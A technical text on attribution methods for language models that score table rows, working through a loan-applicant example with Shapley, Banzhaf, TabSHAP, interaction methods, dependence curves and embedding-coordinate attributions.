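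The scores must therefore be added up over the whole field, with their signs. In a miniature case with three tokens and two coordinates per token, the debt ratio line might have these scores:

(0.21 − 0.26) + (0.02 − 0.05) + (−0.14 + 0.05) = −0.17.

Adding the absolute values instead gives 0.73, which shows no direction and is no longer a share of the total change. Because of completeness, the signed sums for the three fields add up exactly to the change in the model's output from the reference to the applicant. If the model returns 0.61 for the zero reference, that change is −0.09, whereas the Shapley values divided a change of −0.18, so scores from the two methods are not directly comparable.

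Shapley values and integrated gradients can also differ when they use the same reference. Suppose a lender offers the smaller of two amounts, one based on the applicant's income and one on the value of their house. For one applicant the amounts are 100,000 and 300,000, and the reference for both is 0. On the straight line from the reference to the applicant's values, the income amount is always the smaller one, so integrated gradients attribute the entire offer of 100,000 to income. Shapley values attribute 50,000 to each amount, because the offer stays at 0 until both amounts have replaced their references. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same function with smaller numbers and concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective.

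Integrated gradients satisfy another axiom, implementation invariance, which requires the same scores for any two networks that compute the same function. For a language model, that function takes embeddings as its input. Two models that return the same output for every prompt could therefore have different integrated gradients if their embeddings are arranged differently, but they would have the same Shapley values and LIME scores.

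The method needs access to the model's weights, so it can't be used on models that are available only through a company's interface. It also needs an output that changes smoothly, such as the probability of "Yes". It can't be applied directly to a number the model writes out, such as "0.52", because the choice of tokens doesn't change smoothly. According to Sundararajan and colleagues, 20 to 300 gradient calculations per case are enough, and the number does not grow with the number of fields. Each calculation takes more time and memory than an ordinary prediction, but *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* still describes gradients as the faster way to approximate Shapley values.

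### How many calls a Shapley estimate takes

An exact calculation needs the output for every set of fields. That is 8 prompts for the applicant, 16,384 for a table with 14 fields and about 2.1 million for one with 21. In practice, software samples. For *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri and colleagues used a routine from the SHAP software that draws a few random orders and adds the fields one by one in each. They give the approximate cost as

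calls = rows × orders × (fields + 1) × background rows.

The "+ 1" is the starting prompt, in which every field is absent. The background rows are the five cluster averages that supply values for absent fields. With 21 fields and four orders, the formula gives the 440 calls per loan (4 × 22 × 5), or 110,000 for the 250 loans they explained. For all their experiments, across three datasets and four models, it gives about 1.2 million calls.

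The true number of calls per loan may be higher. The rule behind the four-order limit assumes about 42 evaluations per order, because the software goes through each order forwards and then backwards. That would make 4 × 42 × 5 = 840 calls per loan.

Averaging over only four orders gives imprecise scores. In the six-order table above, the effect of the debt ratio ranges from −0.12 to −0.22, and an average over four randomly drawn orders has a standard error of about 0.02. That is large relative to income's score of 0.053. The total has no sampling error, because the effects in every order add up to −0.18.

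AlMarri and colleagues estimate that Kernel SHAP would have needed 5 × 21² = 2,205 calls per loan, five times as many. This estimate assumes that the number of sets sampled is the square of the number of fields, but the user can choose to sample fewer. Liu, Witter and colleagues (2024) prove in *Kernel Banzhaf* that regression on a number of sets roughly proportional to n log n, where n is the number of fields, gives bounded errors for a close relative of the Shapley value. They cite similar results for Shapley values.

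Naudot and colleagues tested shortcuts that need fewer model calls. One slides a window over the list of fields and computes Shapley values within it, while every field outside stays in the prompt. For 21 fields and a window of three, this takes at most 19 × 8 = 152 calls. They used GPT-4.1-mini to guess a disease from 4 to 10 symptoms and compared each shortcut with the full calculation. Agreement with the full scores varied most for single deletion, and the window of three fell between single deletion and a full calculation that stored and reused answers. They conclude that accuracy does not fall in proportion to window size.

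In a table, the window makes attribution scores depend on the order of the columns, which is usually arbitrary, because the calculation includes interactions only between neighbouring fields. With a window of two and the order income, debt ratio, time in job, the applicant's time in job has a score of −0.06. Moving debt ratio to the front changes the score to −0.10, even if the model's outputs are the same for both orders.

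### TabSHAP

Chaudhary and colleagues designed TabSHAP for language models that classify table rows. It adapts TokenSHAP (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024), a method for free text. TokenSHAP deletes words from a prompt, reruns the model and measures how similar the new answer's word counts are to those of the original answer. A word's score is the average similarity over the sampled prompts that contain it, minus the average over those that do not.

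The evidence for TokenSHAP is thin. In the main test, Horovicz and Goldshmidt inserted random words into prompts and checked whether the inserted words scored lower than the real ones. The average gap was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 when a language model rated the words itself, and 0.017 for scores assigned at random. Random scores should produce a gap close to zero, so much of the 0.033 could be noise.

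Chaudhary and colleagues keep the with-minus-without calculation and change the rest. They delete whole fields and compare class probabilities instead of words. Their measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two distributions P and Q with the average M = (P + Q)/2, it is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M).

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) between the class distributions P and Q is 0 if they are equal and ln 2 if they have no class in common. The value of a set of fields is its similarity to the full prompt, v(S) = 1 − JSD/ln 2. The method evaluates every set with one field deleted plus a random sample of other non-empty sets, up to 800 in total. For each field, it subtracts the average value of the sets without the field from the average value of the sets with it. It then subtracts the lowest score from all the scores and divides by their sum, so that the final scores are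 never negative and add up to one.

The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, fine-tuned on two yes-or-no tasks. One was to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, using the Adult dataset of 48,842 people and 14 fields. The other used a heart disease dataset of 1,025 patients and 13 fields. The limit of 800 sets covers about 5% of the possible sets for Adult and 10% for heart disease.

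To test the scores, Chaudhary and colleagues deleted up to ten fields per row, starting with the highest-scoring one, and tracked the probability of the class the model had originally predicted. They report that this probability fell sharply on both datasets, and more steeply than when they deleted fields at random or in the order that SHAP gave for XGBoost, a boosted-tree model trained on the same data. They show the results only as curves and don't quantify the gap. The test also removes fields in the same way TabSHAP does when computing its scores, which favours TabSHAP over a ranking made for another model.

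They repeated the test with the Jensen-Shannon divergence replaced by either the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ P ln(P/Q), or the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute changes in probability. Both datasets have only two classes, so the probability of yes determines the entire distribution, and all three measures grow as that probability moves away from its original value. Testing the claim that a divergence captures more than a shift in probability requires a task with three or more classes.

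On the Adult dataset, TabSHAP's overall ranking of fields for the language model had a rank correlation of about 0.65 with the SHAP ranking for XGBoost. Capital gains and marital status were important in both models. The language model appeared to rely more on occupation and education, and XGBoost more on hours worked per week. Chaudhary and colleagues interpret this as the language model favoring fields rich in meaning. That is plausible, since the model can draw on what it learned from text about column names and categories, but the comparison changes both the model and the attribution method. Running TabSHAP on XGBoost as well would show how much of the disagreement comes from the method.

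Chaudhary and colleagues call their scores a tractable proxy for Shapley values. Yet sampling more sets does not bring the scores closer to Shapley values. A with-minus-without average over uniformly drawn sets estimates the Banzhaf value, which is a field's average effect with the same weight on every set:

β_i = (1 / 2^(n−1)) × Σ [ v(S with i) − v(S) ].

The outputs in the example average (0.76 + 0.62 + 0.74 + 0.52)/4 = 0.660 with income and (0.70 + 0.58 + 0.66 + 0.48)/4 = 0.605 without it, so income's Banzhaf value is +0.055. The debt ratio and time in the job get −0.165 and −0.065. Liu, Witter and colleagues prove that Banzhaf values are the coefficients of the best linear fit to all sets, so these scores equal the LIME scores with equal weights. The three scores add up to −0.175, so they don't satisfy efficiency.

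With three fields the difference from the Shapley values is tiny, but it can grow with more fields. With 14 fields, 94% of the possible sets contain between 4 and 10 fields, so a Banzhaf value mostly describes how the model treats rows with several fields missing. Shapley values give each set size the same total weight, so nearly complete rows, which resemble real applications, count for more. The Banzhaf value is still a legitimate choice, but it should be reported under its own name. Some researchers consider it more intuitive because every set counts equally, and others have found it more robust to noise.

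The with-minus-without average is also an inaccurate estimate of the Banzhaf value. Its two averages use different sets of the other fields, so chance differences in those fields affect the score. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) introduced this estimator because it uses every model call to score every field. But in tests on the Adult data with 280 evaluations, Liu, Witter and colleagues measured a median relative squared error of 0.048 for this estimator and 0.0006 for a linear regression. They tested other kinds of model, so the ratio may differ for an LLM. TabSHAP could try the regression on its existing 800 outputs with no extra model calls.

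The similarity measure and the final rescaling cause a bigger problem for the applicant. An output of 0.56 and one of 0.48 are equally far from 0.52, and both get a similarity of 0.999, so the direction of the change is gone before any averaging. Following TabSHAP's steps on all non-empty sets gives raw scores of −0.017 for income, +0.030 for the debt ratio and +0.005 for time in the job. Income is negative because adding it tends to move the output further above 0.52. Subtracting the lowest score and dividing by the sum then gives the last row of this table:

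| Method | Income | Debt ratio | Time in job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single deletion | +0.040 | −0.220 | −0.100 | −0.280 |
| LIME, weight halved per deleted field | +0.051 | −0.182 | −0.076 | −0.207 |
| Banzhaf | +0.055 | −0.165 | −0.065 | −0.175 |
| Shapley | +0.053 | −0.167 | −0.067 | −0.180 |
| TabSHAP | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1.00 |

An applicant who reads the last row would think that income played no part and could easily mistake the debt ratio for a strength. The lowest-scoring field gets exactly zero in every explanation, whatever its effect on the output. The scores also add up to one whether the fields moved the output by 0.18 or by 0.01. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) makes the general point that the size and sign of an attribution get their meaning from completeness, the requirement that the scores add up to the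 actual change in the output.

TabSHAP's ranking can fail its own deletion test. The model predicts yes for the applicant with probability 0.52, and deleting the top-ranked field, the debt ratio, raises that probability to 0.74 instead of lowering it. The ranking and the test should agree better for confident predictions, where deleting fields mostly lowers the model's confidence. The published curves average over many rows, so they do not show how often the ranking and the test disagree.

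### Effects that belong to two fields together

All the scores in the table above give one number per field, but some effects belong to a combination. In the example, the joint effect of the debt ratio and time in the job is what the two do together beyond the sum of what each does alone:

v(both) − v(debt) − v(time) + v(none) = 0.48 − 0.58 − 0.66 + 0.70 = −0.06.

Two years in the job lowers the output by 0.04 when the prompt is otherwise empty and by 0.10 when it also includes the debt ratio. The Shapley calculation splits the extra −0.06 equally between the two fields, so the applicant's score of −0.067 for time in the job combines that field's small effect on its own with a share of the larger joint effect. A short time in the job might not hurt an applicant with little debt, but a reader can't tell that from the score alone.

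Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, give the example of a review that says "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that give each word a single score mark "never" and "fails" as positive, although the praise comes from the two words together. Longer texts have too many word combinations to check them all, and earlier methods for scoring interactions could handle only about 20 inputs.

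SPEX rests on the observation that few combinations matter. It rewrites v as a sum of Fourier coefficients, one for each set T of inputs:

F(T) = (1/2^n) × Σ (−1)^|S∩T| v(S), summed over all sets S.

SPEX then chooses its sample of prompts so that each measurement adds up a known group of coefficients. If only one coefficient in a group is large, an error-correcting code, a method for repairing damaged messages in data transmission, identifies it. SPEX subtracts the coefficients it has found and repeats the search on what remains. When Kang, Butler and colleagues applied it to texts with up to about 1,000 inputs, its formula predicted the model's output for randomly shortened texts up to 20% better than methods with one score per input. The approach can fail if many combinations matter. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) supports the assumption that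 few do, as it found that the vast majority of interactions in LLMs were close to zero.

SPEX is poorly suited to a typical table. With the settings from its experiments, 14 fields would take around 15,000 prompts, hardly fewer than the 16,384 needed for the exact calculation. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many prompts as SPEX. It uses the observation that if three inputs matter jointly, pairs among them usually matter too. Boosted trees learn this kind of structure well, so ProxySPEX runs the language model on random subsets of the inputs, trains boosted trees to predict its outputs and reads the interactions from the trees. The tests used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n prompts per case, where n is the number of inputs. For 21 fields that would be roughly 180 to 740 prompts, about as many as AlMarri and colleagues used for scores without interactions.

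Butler and colleagues justify leaving SHAP out of their comparison by citing an earlier finding that its scores predict the outputs for shortened texts worse than a constant would. This finding counts less against SHAP than it seems to, because Shapley values are meant to divide up the difference between the outputs for the full and empty prompts, not to predict the outputs for partial prompts. In the applicant's case, adding the Shapley values of the features in each prompt to the empty prompt's 0.70 explains 90% of the variation over the eight prompts. The best linear fit, whose coefficients are the Banzhaf values, explains 96%.

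A newer method, ProxySHAP, also trains trees on the model's outputs but computes Shapley or Banzhaf interactions from them without the Fourier step. According to *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026), its estimates stayed close to the true values across datasets, and only a regression method with many model calls did better.

The tests of SPEX and ProxySPEX used film reviews, question answering and captioned images, not table rows, so it is unclear how accurate the two methods are for serialised tables. It is also unclear how useful their results are to a reader, since a table with 21 fields has 210 pairs, and Kang, Butler and colleagues acknowledge that going through interactions by hand is slow. A lender would probably report only the few largest interactions, such as the −0.06 interaction between this applicant's debt ratio and time in the job.

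## Dependence plots and simple stand-in models

The scores for income so far all describe the applicant at an income of 42,000. A dependence plot covers a range of incomes. To draw one, the lender rewrites the applicant's row several times with different incomes, leaves the debt ratio and time in the job alone, and records the output:

| Income in the prompt | 30,000 | 42,000 | 50,000 | 65,000 | 115,000 |
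|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

The same outputs went into income's scores under the different removal rules. They rise with income across the whole range, but more and more slowly. Going from 42,000 to 50,000 adds 0.04, and so does going from 50,000 to 65,000.

### Four kinds of curve

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, call a curve for a single row an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. For row i, with x_i,−j standing for all its fields except field j, the curve is

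ICE_i(v) = F(T(v, x_i,−j)),

where v runs over the values of field j. Partial dependence, which the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, is the average of the ICE curves of all N rows in the table:

PD(v) = (1/N) × Σ ICE_i(v).

At v = 65,000, it gives the average output if every borrower in the table had an income of 65,000 and their other values stayed the same.

A partial dependence curve shows an average, which can hide opposite effects. Suppose that as income rises from 30,000 to 90,000, the output for an employed applicant goes from 0.4 to 0.6 and the output for a self-employed one goes from 0.6 to 0.4. The average is 0.5 at both incomes. If both outputs change at a steady rate, the curve is flat at 0.5, although income moves each applicant's output by 0.2. A curve that falls as income rises need not be a mistake. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*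 (2026) points out that exceptionally high incomes may go with volatile self-employment or irregular cash flow, which can legitimately lower the probability of repayment.

Goldstein and colleagues simulated the same situation. Each unit of one input raises the result by 5 when a second input is positive and lowers it by 5 when the second input is negative. When they trained boosted trees on 1,000 rows of this data, the partial dependence curve was nearly flat, but the ICE curves formed two groups, one rising and one falling. They found a milder version in Boston house-price data, where the average effect of the homes' age was close to zero. When they started all the curves from the same point and coloured them by number of rooms, they saw that the curves tended to rise in districts with larger homes and fall in the others.

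Partial dependence also puts each income into every row, including rows whose debt payments contradict it. An obvious remedy is to average only the outputs of borrowers who really earn about v. But suppose the model ignores income and uses only the debt ratio. If high earners tend to have lower debt ratios, this curve slopes upwards anyway. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, avoids both problems by averaging changes in the output instead of its level. The result is an accumulated local effects (ALE) curve:

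ALE(v) = ∫ E[ ∂F/∂x_j given x_j = z ] dz − constant, with z running from the lowest value to v.

A prompt has no derivative with respect to income, but in practice the method needs only differences. The lender divides the incomes into intervals and moves each borrower to the two edges of their own interval:

| Borrower's income | Interval | Output at lower edge | Output at upper edge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
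| 30,000 | 20,000 to 40,000 | 0.40 | 0.46 | +0.06 |
| 35,000 | 20,000 to 40,000 | 0.44 | 0.48 | +0.04 |
| 45,000 | 40,000 to 60,000 | 0.50 | 0.53 | +0.03 |
| 55,000 | 40,000 to 60,000 | 0.58 | 0.59 | +0.01 |

The average change is +0.05 in the lower interval and +0.02 in the upper one, so the curve goes from 0 at 20,000 to 0.05 at 40,000 and 0.07 at 60,000. The constant then shifts the curve so that its average over the borrowers is zero. No borrower's income is moved far from its real value, so the rows stay nearly consistent. The method also needs few model calls, which matters with a language model. It takes two calls per row however many intervals there are, so 1,000 rows need 2,000 calls, while partial dependence at 40 different incomes would need 40,000.

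A SHAP dependence plot for income is built from attributions, with one dot per row showing the row's actual income on the horizontal axis and income's Shapley value on the vertical axis. This takes a lot of computation if the lender wants only one curve, but the same set of Shapley values can be used to plot every field. Such a plot can contradict the explanation the model generates of how it uses a field.

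The four curves answer different questions, and they look quite different for the employed and self-employed applicants:

| Curve | Question | From 30,000 to 90,000 |
|---|---|---|
| ICE | How would this applicant's output change? | 0.4 to 0.6 if employed, 0.6 to 0.4 if self-employed |
| Partial dependence | What would the average output be if everyone had this income? | 0.5 throughout |
| ALE | How do small changes in income affect people who earn about this much? | no change |
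| SHAP dependence | What score does income get in rows with this income? | −0.05 to +0.05 if employed, +0.05 to −0.05 if self-employed |

The last row assumes the interventional rule and a table in which both jobs are equally common at both incomes. For the employed applicant earning 90,000, adding income before the job doesn't change the average output, which is 0.5 at either income. Adding it after the job raises the output from 0.5 to 0.6. Income's Shapley value is the average of 0 and 0.10, which is 0.05, and the job gets the other 0.05. The dots therefore show that something other than income matters, but they span only half of the change in output that the applicant would see, so the ICE curve is the right choice for advising one person.

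### When the value is text

The incomes 39,999 and 40,000 are almost the same input to a model that reads income as a number, but as text in a prompt they share no digits. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found that language models represent a number internally digit by digit, with a separate circular pattern for each digit. This fits models' arithmetic errors, which often affect single digits instead of clustering around the right value. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports that representations are also distorted where numbers gain a digit, as between 99 and 100. If a lender's model has the same property, an income curve could jump between 99,999 and 100,000 for reasons unrelated to lending.

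Shah, Marupudi and colleagues (2023), cited in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, found that language models' number representations reflect distance, size and ratio, much like the mental number line in people. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026) therefore goes too far in claiming that tokenisation makes language models discard magnitude altogether. How smooth the representations are may depend on the task. *Understanding LLM Embeddings for Regression* (2024) used the older model T5-XXL to measure how much the target value changes per unit of distance between embeddings. The embeddings tended to be smoother than ordinary numeric features on tasks where they gave better predictions, and less smooth where they gave worse ones.

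Round numbers are another possible source of bumps. Shaikh, Dandekar and colleagues (2024), in *CBEval*, asked GPT-4o-mini which of two stocks to invest in if one made a loss i% of the time, and varied i from 0 to 100. The curve for the probability of choosing stock A was jagged, with peaks at multiples of 10, instead of the steady trend they expected. The larger GPT-4o gave almost a step function, preferring the other stock at any loss rate above 0%. This is weak evidence about tables because it comes from one short prompt and old models, and the paper is inconsistent about which stock made the losses in the jagged curve.

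The output may favour round numbers too. When Shaikh and colleagues had a model grade 1,000 essays from 1 to 100, it mostly gave multiples of 5, most often 65. A curve drawn from probabilities the model writes out may therefore rise in steps.

Units can cause bigger problems. A model that reads "income: 3500" may take the figure for monthly pay, which would be 42,000 a year. As the lender lowers the income along the plot's axis, the output could then fall and suddenly recover. Writing "per year" in every prompt should help if the lender's real prompts also include it.

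The choice of test values can hide all of this. If every income on the axis is a multiple of 10,000, the curve may look smooth even though the model treats 41,873 differently from nearby round numbers. The line between the points then represents outputs that nobody has checked. A lender can add a few close values, such as 39,999, 40,000 and 40,001, and see whether the outputs vary more across them than across repeated calls with the same prompt.

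The rest of the prompt also affects the curve. *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry* (2026) had four language models score patients' risk of hospitalisation, and found that clinically insignificant details significantly destabilised the scores in all four. The wording of the prompt had its own effect, which differed between models. The dataset is simpler than real psychiatric records, but the result suggests checking that the curve for a field that should not matter is flat, and that the curve for income keeps its shape when the lender rewords the instructions or reorders the fields.

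### What the model infers from a changed value

Changing one field in a prompt may also change what a language model assumes about things the prompt does not mention. Gui and Toubia (2023) show this with shopping decisions in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*. They told GPT-4o-mini that it was a customer looking at one of 40 grocery products, varied the price from zero to twice the normal level, and asked whether it would buy. Among 1,000 people who took a similar survey, demand fell as the price rose, but the model's demand, averaged over 50 answers per price, rose at first and then fell.

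The model probably inferred other details of the situation from the price. When Gui and Toubia prompted it to fill in missing details, a higher price for the product also raised its answers for the price on the last visit, the price of the competing product and the number of days until the expiry date. These things go together in ordinary data because expensive shops charge more for everything, but an experiment is supposed to change only the price.

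Adding the missing details to the prompt did not fully solve the problem. When the prompt for Coca-Cola included the competitor's price, the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola if and only if it cost no more than the competitor. This made the curve a single step, which is implausible for real shoppers. In a separate test, adding facts about each customer made the predictions more accurate at first, but adding more facts then made them less accurate. Telling the model that the price had been drawn at random worked better, reducing GPT-4o-mini's average error from 0.532 to 0.397.

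The same could happen with "income: 115000". The model may infer a profession, an age or a city that the row does not give, and the curve then includes the effects of these guesses. Gui and Toubia treat this as an error because they want to predict what people would do. But a lender wants to describe the model it uses, so the guesses belong in the curve. Telling the model that the income was random would produce a curve for a prompt that the lender never uses for real applicants. Even so, the lender's curve does not show the effect of income with everything else equal, because only the text of the other fields stayed the same.

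### Testing whether a curve goes the right way

Lenders often expect a model's output to move in only one direction as a field increases. *Talking Trees* (2025) gives the standard definition of this property. A model is monotonically nondecreasing in income if, for any two rows that differ only in income, the row with the higher income gets an output at least as high. The applicant's five outputs pass this test, but five points for one person are weak evidence that the model passes it in general.

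*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* proves that a single LIME coefficient with the wrong sign shows only that the model is inaccurate somewhere, which isn't enough for an applicant to contest their own decision. The paper mentions ICE curves as a more direct check. *Talking Trees* turns these curves into an index by varying a field from its minimum to its maximum in every test row and counting the rows whose curves never move in the wrong direction. The index is +1 if all rows pass.

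*Talking Trees* applied the index to decision trees that GPT-5 had built, not to GPT-5's own predictions. Tests of this kind on a language model's own scores for table rows seem to be rare. A lender could run one, though, and scoring 200 applicants at 20 incomes each would take 4,000 calls. The counting rule treats a dip of 0.001 the same as a dip of 0.2, which is a problem when outputs are noisy. If the lender estimates each output from 50 sampled answers, the standard error is about 0.07 for outputs near 0.5, so the estimated curve will almost certainly dip somewhere even if the true curve is flat. Using token probabilities, or counting only dips larger than the noise, would make more sense.

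### The effect on the model and the effect in the world

The applicant's curve shows that the model gives 0.60 instead of 0.52 when the prompt states an income of 65,000. Showing that people become more likely to repay when their income rises by 23,000 would require evidence about borrowers themselves, because the model may be wrong about them.

Researchers often ignore this distinction. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, examined 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42% drew conclusions about the data instead of the model. They then tested the practice on simulated data in which the true effects were known and linear. The explanations often showed the wrong direction for an effect, and these errors became more common as the number of features grew.

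For SHAP, part of the reason is that an interventional score in a linear model is the coefficient times the distance from the average. Suppose each extra 1,000 of income adds 0.004 to the output and the average income is 65,000. An applicant with an income of 42,000 gets a score of 0.004 × (42 − 65) = −0.092, which is negative even though income has a positive effect on the output. Ragodos and colleagues suggest dividing the score by that distance, which gives back 0.004. A SHAP dependence plot of a linear model shows the same coefficient as the slope of the line on which the dots lie. The coefficient still describes the model rather than actual borrowers, and Ragodos and colleagues recommend using explanations only to suggest hypotheses that other methods can test.

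The gap can be wider with a language model. The tree model learned its income curve from past borrowers, but a language model that was never trained on the lender's table takes its curve largely from what people have written about income and debt. Its curve may therefore describe a common belief about lending that does not hold for this lender's customers.

Partial dependence curves can also be manipulated deliberately. *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning* (Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek, 2021) shows how to change a curve without touching the model, by altering the other columns of the dataset used to compute the average and leaving the plotted column as it was. For neural networks that predict heart disease, this could change the direction of the curve for age. Curves for complex models were easier to manipulate than curves for simple ones. An auditor can defend against this by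 choosing the rows, or by using ICE curves for real applicants, since each curve uses only that applicant's row. With a language model, the auditor must also check the prompt, because a lender could pick whichever wording produces the most acceptable curve.

### Whether one simple function can describe the model

Dependence curves can be added to form a surrogate for the whole model. Apley shows that any model of a fixed list of fields can be split into an average output, one ALE curve per field, a term for each pair of fields, and terms for larger groups. If the pair and group terms are small, the curves describe the model almost completely. In the example of the employed and self-employed applicants, the curves for income and job are both flat, so the surrogate gives every applicant 0.5 and misses the variation, which is all in the pair term.

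In August 2026, Garnelo and Czarnecki looked for another kind of simple stand-in by asking which familiar learning method, if any, makes the same predictions as Claude Opus 4.6 when the prompt contains a labelled table. They started from 17 well-known real datasets and two artificial ones, and split each 25 times into labelled rows and test rows. They numbered the columns instead of naming them, so the model could not use knowledge about topics such as income or blood pressure. The model answered without tools.

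Famous datasets have been on the internet for decades, so the answers might have been in the model's training data. To check, Garnelo and Czarnecki removed all rows of one class from the labelled examples and asked the model to classify those rows. A method that learns only from the examples can't predict a class missing from them, and eight classical methods scored zero. Claude recovered the missing labels almost perfectly for the breast cancer and iris datasets, and largely recovered them for the banknote and wine datasets.

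This is good evidence of memorisation, though the test could also flag a model that has memorised nothing. The breast cancer data has two classes and the prompt mentioned both, so a model might predict the missing class just because the test rows look unfamiliar. Garnelo and Czarnecki cautiously dropped these four datasets. They also dropped four others on which no classical method beat guessing, which left nine real datasets and the two artificial ones.

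Memorisation can also distort dependence plots. If a model remembers a row from a public dataset, it may recall the label when every value is correct but have to work out a prediction once any value changes. The ICE curve could then have a spike at the true value that no other row's curve would show. Removing one class from the examples, as Garnelo and Czarnecki did, is a useful check for memorisation before drawing curves from a public table.

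They then tested five explanations for the model's poor accuracy on tables. On their scale, always guessing the most common class scores 0 and the best classical method on the original data scores 1.

| Suspected cause | Test | Result for Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Classes overlap | Move one class away from the other in five steps | Improved least of all methods, and stayed far below them even with no overlap |
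| Text hides the columns | Include the answer as one column among up to 60 others | Found and copied it almost every time |
| Long numerals | Round values to 1, 4 or 8 decimal places | No change |
| Too many test rows at once | Send all, half or a quarter of them per prompt | Scores of 0.422, 0.412 and 0.407 |
| Too many columns | Mix the columns at random into 1, 2, 4 or more new ones | Accuracy fell as columns were added |

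The tests ruled out all but the last explanation. Claude was the only one of nine methods whose accuracy fell as the number of columns grew, and from about 16 columns it did no better on most datasets than guessing the most common class. Garnelo and Czarnecki confirmed the pattern by spreading artificial two-column data over as many as 64 columns without adding or removing information. The rounding test is less conclusive than the others. It shows that shorter numerals don't help, but the model still receives even a number with one decimal place as tokens.

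When a table has only two columns, a model's predictions can be mapped across the whole range of inputs. Garnelo and Czarnecki gave Claude 60 labelled points from each of 20 artificial tasks, such as spirals and checkerboards, and had it classify a grid of 400 points ten times in different orders. They compared its majority answers with those of 252 versions of classical methods. The closest match, agreeing with Claude on 91.6% of the grid, was a Gaussian process, which labels a point from the examples around it, giving closer ones more influence. Copying the label of the nearest example gave 91.0% agreement. The open model Qwen3-235B-A22B also behaved most like distance-based methods. The models could hardly make such predictions if tokenisation discarded magnitude, as *Overlooked and Underutilized* claims it does.

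High agreement doesn't prove that Claude computes distances, because two methods that are usually right will usually agree. Claude's own description of its rule was a much worse guide, since the stated rule and the predictions both matched the data in only 6 of the 20 tasks.

On the benchmark of nine real and two artificial tables, the best of the 252 classical versions agreed with Claude on only 64.8% of predictions, and the top 30 all scored between 64.0% and 64.8%. Claude's answers were correct 64.3% of the time, so the true labels predicted them about as well as the best stand-in did. Garnelo and Czarnecki also tried to imitate a model that guesses more as tables get wider, by replacing a growing share of each method's predictions with the most common class. This raised agreement by at most 0.64 percentage points.

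The classical methods, like Claude, learned from the true labels, and none was trained to imitate Claude's answers. A surrogate in the usual sense is trained on the model's answers, so it might do considerably better than 64.8%. One example would be a decision tree trained on the model's answers for 200 loans and tested on its answers for 50 others. However, Claude's answers on these tables were randomly sampled, so some would probably change in a second run, and a fixed formula can't reproduce that random variation.

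The study is also limited because most of it concerns one model and the retained tables have fewer than 1,000 rows. Garnelo works at Fundamental Technologies, and she and Czarnecki have written a paper for the company about its tabular models, so the conclusion that purpose-built models remain the right tool suits the company's commercial interest. The result may not carry over to the lender's prompt, which has meaningful column names and no labelled borrowers. A model that scores applicants from general knowledge about lending could follow a much simpler rule than one that has to learn from examples in the prompt.

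The two-column result suggests what the curves may look like when the prompt contains labelled borrowers. If the model mostly follows the nearest examples, the applicant's income curve will stay level while the same borrower is nearest and jump when another becomes nearest. Replacing a borrower in the prompt would move the jump.

When each prompt has 21 fields, a plot that varies income and debt ratio holds the other 19 fixed, so the good match on two-column tasks doesn't apply to it. The plot correctly records the model's outputs for this applicant, but another applicant's plot may look quite different. A lender can measure how much this matters by adding up the average curves for all the fields and checking how well the sum predicts the model's outputs for new applicants.

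## Attribution when the inputs are embeddings or internal features

When a classifier uses embeddings, a language model turns an applicant's row into a list of, say, 768 numbers, and boosted trees predict repayment from that list rather than from columns such as income. SHAP can treat each number as a column and calculate that coordinate 417 lowered this applicant's output by 0.03. This may be correct about the trees, but the applicant can't act on it.

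Some published studies rank embedding features alongside ordinary columns. *Interpretable multimodal machine learning for diagnosis of drug-resistant tuberculosis* combined chest X-ray embeddings with patient records. The most influential feature was "emb_730", ahead of the patient's number of daily contacts and employment status. *Enriching Tabular Data with Contextual LLM Embeddings* (2024) added embeddings from two older language models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, to the columns of the Adult income table. Features from both models ranked in the top ten.

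### The rotation argument

Coordinate 417 has no name, and its score also depends on a choice of axes that may be arbitrary. Take an embedding with only two coordinates and the model f(z) = z₁. At the point z = (1, 0), with (0, 0) as the reference, the first coordinate gets a score of 1 and the second gets 0. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees and describe the same points with new coordinates:

u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

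The point is now (0.707, 0.707) and the model is f = 0.707 u₁ + 0.707 u₂, which still returns 1. For a linear model and a single reference point, Shapley values and integrated gradients both equal the coefficient times the distance from the reference, so each coordinate gets 0.707 × 0.707 = 0.5. The function and the input are the same as before, but the scores have changed from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5).

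Rotating the axes can also make a score negative. At z = (1, 1), the original scores are again 1 and 0. Rotating the axes anticlockwise by 22.5 degrees changes them to +1.21 and −0.21.

The axioms behind Shapley values don't prevent scores from changing when the axes are rotated. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) lists two relevant axioms. The null player axiom, which the paper calls dummy, gives a score of zero to any feature the model does not use. The model does not use z₂ in the original axes but uses both coordinates after the rotation, so the axiom holds in both cases even though the scores differ. Affine scale invariance keeps the scores the same when someone converts one feature from dollars to thousands of dollars, but it does not cover mixing two features together.

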